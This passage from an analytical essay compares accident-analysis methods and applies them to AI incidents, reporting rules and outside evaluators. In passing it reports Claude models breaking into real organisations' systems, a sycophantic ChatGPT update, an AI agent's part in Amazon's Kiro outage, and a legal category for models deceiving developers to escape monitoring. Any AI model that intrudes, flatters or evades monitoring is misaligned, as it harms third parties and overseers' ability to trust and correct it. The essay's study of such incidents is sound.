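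Voting among analysts removes mistakes only if the analysts make different ones. Stanton and colleagues analysed the Tempe crash with eight methods, and their mistaken account of the disabled brakes appeared in nearly every analysis, so a majority vote would have kept it.

### Different methods, different causes

Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol in 2014. The two that used STAMP shared 65 percent of their causal factors, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38 percent. The overlap between the methods was only 8 percent. The STAMP analysts recommended changes at more levels, while the AcciMap analysts concentrated on the system as a whole.

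Different teams wrote the four studies, so part of the gap between methods comes from differences between the teams. The teams may also have divided the same facts into larger or smaller factors, which would lower the overlap without real disagreement. Still, 8 percent is so far below 38 percent that the choice of method probably mattered.

*Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) has the same difficulty. Separate analysts applied AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to an accident in the Mangatepopo gorge in New Zealand, where six students and their teacher drowned. The results differed significantly, but because different analysts used each method, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the methods. Salmon and colleagues recommended using AcciMap with a list of typical failures for each industry. Such a list would probably make analysts more consistent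 but not necessarily more accurate, since they would all leave out the regulator if the list had no entry for it.

A study of a British train crash found much less difference between methods. In February 2007 an express derailed on faulty points at Grayrigg, in Cumbria, and one passenger died. Five days earlier, a track manager who had volunteered to inspect the points forgot to do so. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the derailment with AcciMap, STAMP and the version of the Swiss Cheese Model that Australian transport investigators use. With all three, they traced the causes from the track up to the regulator. STAMP showed missing feedback most clearly but took about twice as long.

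The study's design made agreement likely. One researcher did two of the analyses and the other did the third, then they discussed their differences until they agreed. Both also worked from the same official report, so they shared its gaps. The methods showed them which facts were missing but could not supply them. They had to leave the government level of the AcciMap empty, and with STAMP they could not determine whether years of reorganisation at Network Rail, the company that runs the tracks, had made the railway more dangerous.

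Safety researchers have long warned that investigators find the causes their method leads them to look for. Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, argues that methods that require direct technical causes tend to make individuals look guilty. Underwood and Waterson mention that people who apply the Swiss cheese model too rigidly may instead blame senior managers for everything and overlook what happened at the front line. An analyst can guard against both errors by deciding beforehand what evidence would clear the operator or the managers.

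### Hindsight and the missing denominator

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a past decision by an outcome that the people making it could not have known. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical episodes and told some of them how the episode had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they had been told.

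Accident analysts always know the ending, and they usually study only the cases that went wrong. Suppose a company launches 50 updates. Its testers raise doubts before 20 of them, and two of those 20 cause harm. Someone who investigates the two harmful launches will find an ignored warning both times:

P(warning | harm) = 2/2 = 1, but P(harm | warning) = 2/20 = 0.1.

A manager deciding how to respond to the next warning faces the second figure. A one-in-ten chance of harm may be a good reason to delay, but it makes a much weaker case against the manager than "they were warned every time". OpenAI has not published the comparable figure for its testers' warnings. CAST's rule of asking why a decision made sense at the time helps with tone and with finding further causes, but it does not provide that figure.

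There is also no agreed rule for when to stop gathering evidence. HPOG and Leveson have rules for how far up an analysis should go, but not for how much evidence is enough. Underwood and Waterson point out that the Grayrigg investigators would have needed a wider and longer inquiry to fill the gaps, and that a lack of time, money or records might have prevented one.

Investigators can reasonably stop asking why when another answer would not change what anyone could do. At Grayrigg, the track manager had combined two inspections partly because of short winter days, scarce staff and rules from 2005 that restricted access to the track. Network Rail could change those rules, so it was worth tracing the decision back to them. The reasons for the rules matter more to a minister than to a maintenance manager, so where to stop depends on whom the analysis is for. Investigators should state where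 they stopped, as the two firms Cruise hired did, and why.

### Longer lists and fewer accidents

There appears to be no study showing that organisations which use AcciMap or CAST go on to have fewer accidents than similar organisations which do not. Researchers have mostly measured agreement, ease of use and the range of factors found. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared practitioners' results with those of experts, found a weak to moderate match, and concluded that the methods still need to be shown to work. Even a perfect match would not show that the experts' recommendations prevent accidents.

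A direct test would have to be enormous. Suppose a company has one serious accident every 20 years on average, and a better method would prevent a fifth of them. If N is the expected number of accidents among companies without the method, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement when

0.2N / √(1.8N) ≥ 2.8, so N ≈ 350.

Such a study would have to follow about 700 companies in each group for ten years, so its absence is weak evidence against the methods. Their main claimed benefit is still unproven, though.

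Medicine offers some indirect support. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled malpractice claims to improve practices and helped to sharply reduce deaths. New equipment and training may also have contributed. The project also drew on many cases together, whereas an AcciMap usually covers one.

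Unlike railway investigators, AI developers can run the same model again with a proposed repair in place. Anthropic did this when it gave a model a working way to give up on an impossible task. Replays can test changes to a model, its instructions or its tools, but not whether a new safety manager would have stopped a launch.

Until better evidence exists, a thorough analysis can give false comfort. Kroll and colleagues criticise "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", including audits and documentation that nobody has shown to make systems safer. They also describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem was safe for the 737 MAX-8 because it had performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. An AI company could make a similar mistake by offering a detailed account of its last incident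 as evidence that its next model is safe. The account covers only one route to harm, in a system the company has probably changed since.

### What outsiders can find out

Someone outside the company usually has to work from news stories, court papers, incident databases and whatever the company publishes. News stories come first, but they favour dramatic cases and can get technical details wrong, as they did about the brakes in Tempe. Lawsuits can make internal documents public, but each side chooses what to quote. Companies have the best evidence, but they also have the strongest reason to be selective about what they publish.

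The databases depend heavily on these same sources. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. They had experts label the goals, technology and technical failures in 41 cases from the AI Incident Database, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". Slightly more than half of the labels were "potential". The share is probably higher for the causes alone, because the total includes labels for a system's goal, which is nearly always known.

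When a report lacked technical details, the experts could draw on earlier incidents with similar goals and technology. This is sensible, but they may then treat one guess as evidence for the next. If they had guessed that three failed translation systems suffered from biased data, they might give a fourth the same label only because of those guesses. Analysts who count causes in the database should leave out potential causes, or at least count them separately. The labels also cover only technical causes, so counting them cannot show that management matters less than software.

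Companies miss some of their own failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They add that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely used system for recording near misses. Such a system would also help counter hindsight bias, because it would record warnings and errors that did not end in harm.

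### How reporting forms treat cause

A company that reports an incident must fit its explanation into a form. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's form with one from the OECD and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

| Form | Questions about cause | Information about the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" Definitive root causes can wait for the final report | Mainly its identity, such as a serial number and software version |
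| OECD | Direct cause or contributing factor; categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error; failures in data, model or system | How people used it, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted |
| CSET proposal | Detailed categories from the first report | Technical documents describing the system, its model and its data |

The Commission's wording encourages a single-cause answer. After the Kiro outage, Amazon could have written only "misconfigured access controls". The OECD's version would have let Amazon describe the AI agent as a contributing factor, which is closer to what happened. But "human error" is also one of the OECD's categories, and a busy manager may choose only that.

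Any of these forms would be more useful if the company also stated what else had to be true for the harm to happen, which safeguards relied on the same information, and who had received earlier warnings. To provide this information later, the company would need to have kept the right records. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving organisational records, such as approvals and design changes, as well as technical logs.

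A good reporting form can capture a great deal. *Evaluation of construct and criterion-referenced validity* describes a test of a near-miss form based on systems thinking, in which the completed forms had a high average hit rate when compared with interviews. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues reviewed how researchers had used systems methods and recommended upgrading incident reporting. Better forms would help every later analyst, whichever method they use.

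### Who has to report, and when

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies must report a serious incident within 2 days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone dies, and 15 days otherwise. The Act covers incidents that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", so a company cannot avoid reporting merely by blaming the person who used the system.

Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the duties for those. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

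California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
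- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition instead of an earlier threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

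This definition would probably have missed the incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The sycophantic ChatGPT update does not fit any of the four kinds either. Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts, but another company in the same position could lawfully keep quiet in California.

Short deadlines get facts to the authorities quickly, but they also lock early explanations into the record. A report on Anthropic's break-ins filed within 15 days would have given the test setup as the main cause, an explanation the company withdrew in September. The NTSB took twenty months to finish its report on Tempe. Authorities need both an early report on what happened and a later one on why it happened, and they should treat the first explanation as provisional. The Commission's form allows for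 this by leaving the definitive causes to a final report.

### Investigators with and without legal powers

No American agency investigates AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates crashes. The closest equivalents are outside evaluators to whom AI companies gave inside access in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to employees'. Later, in November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

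| | NTSB | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law, with power to subpoena records | The company's permission | Agreements with the company |
| Scope | The accident and whatever contributed to it | Access similar to an employee's | Work agreed in advance |
| Company's influence on publication | It can supply facts and comments, but the NTSB decides | It cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

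Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. The evaluators have a similar daily presence but lack the examiners' legal authority. Because they depend on the company's permission, they may hesitate to report a finding that could lose them their access. They also cannot require a contractor or a rival company to answer questions, which would matter in a case like Anthropic's misunderstanding with its contractor Irregular.

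Evaluators inside a company do have one advantage over the NTSB, which usually arrives after an accident. They could record warnings, overruled objections and near misses as they occur, before anyone knows the outcomes. After 50 launches, they would know how common these events are, which an investigator of a single bad launch would not. METR could start such a log at Anthropic without a new law if its access covers release decisions.

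Insurers could also obtain evidence, because they can attach conditions to the money they pay out. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. They also want a shared database, mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Several of them work for insurers that would profit from a larger market, but the plan could still produce evidence, since a company may answer an insurer's questions even if it ignores a researcher's. The public would benefit only if insurers shared the reports, or at least their findings.

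### Analyses drafted by language models

Language models could make these methods practical for ordinary incidents by reducing the work involved. In an early attempt, which had mixed results, Fowler, Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025, *Air Accident Analysis with AI*) asked ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, to analyse British Airways flight 5390 with CAST and AcciMap. The plane's cockpit window had blown out in 1990 after a mechanic fitted it with the wrong bolts.

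The text was usable, but the researchers had to correct or extend most of it. The model's first attempt covered only the maintenance technicians and their procedures. When the researchers asked for more, the second attempt left out air traffic control, and the third placed controllers under the command of the flight crew. The model also gave a wrong part number, and its AcciMap diagrams were still superficial after several rounds of feedback.

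The researchers accepted all 13 of the model's safety constraints without changes, which seems generous. The list includes refresher training, regular audits and "robust feedback systems", and most of it would suit almost any maintenance accident. The official report had been public for decades, so the exercise tested only whether the model could arrange causes that were already known.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which language models had to explain 12 past software failures in driverless mining trucks from Volvo Autonomous Solutions. For each failure, the models received a brief fault report, a recording from the truck and the software from before the repair. Several copies of one model worked separately, each using a different technique, such as fault trees or repeated "why" questions. Explanations that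 several copies reached independently ranked higher.

| | Team of models | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| Named the faulty file in its top three explanations | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Typical cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

With only 12 cases, a difference of two could be chance. The disagreement between the two engineers who rated the team's explanations is more striking. Both knew the correct repair, but one accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine cases and the other in only four. So people can disagree about a cause even when they know which change fixed the problem. In three cases, the models identified the right file or module but neither engineer accepted the explanation.

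The test also used a narrow definition of cause. Seegers and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the eventual change to the software, so a model got no credit for pointing out that managers had cut testing, even if this was true. That is reasonable for engineers who need to get a truck running again, but a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would perform a CAST analysis.

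At these prices, a company could commission 30 analyses of one incident for about $260 and see which findings recur. Agreement among copies of one model would be weaker evidence than agreement among 30 people, because the copies are likely to miss the same things. Voting can also give a low rank to a correct answer that only one analyst finds. This happened in the analysis of a truck that stopped at the edge of a forbidden drop and, in some repeated runs, drove onto it. Briefly exceeding the speed limit had switched off the search for dangerous terrain, though the person who reported the fault blamed the speed control. One copy identified the actual cause, but its explanation ranked third.

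That copy had never seen the reporter's theory. Seegers and colleagues removed such theories from the shared description and gave them to one copy, which was told to look for evidence for and against them. The single model saw the speed-control theory from the start and built all three of its explanations around it. In another case, however, the copy that examined the reporter's theory was the only one to find an explanation that both engineers gave top marks. When a company has already announced a cause, human investigators could divide the work in the same way, with one member of the team testing the company's explanation and the others starting from the logs without having read it.
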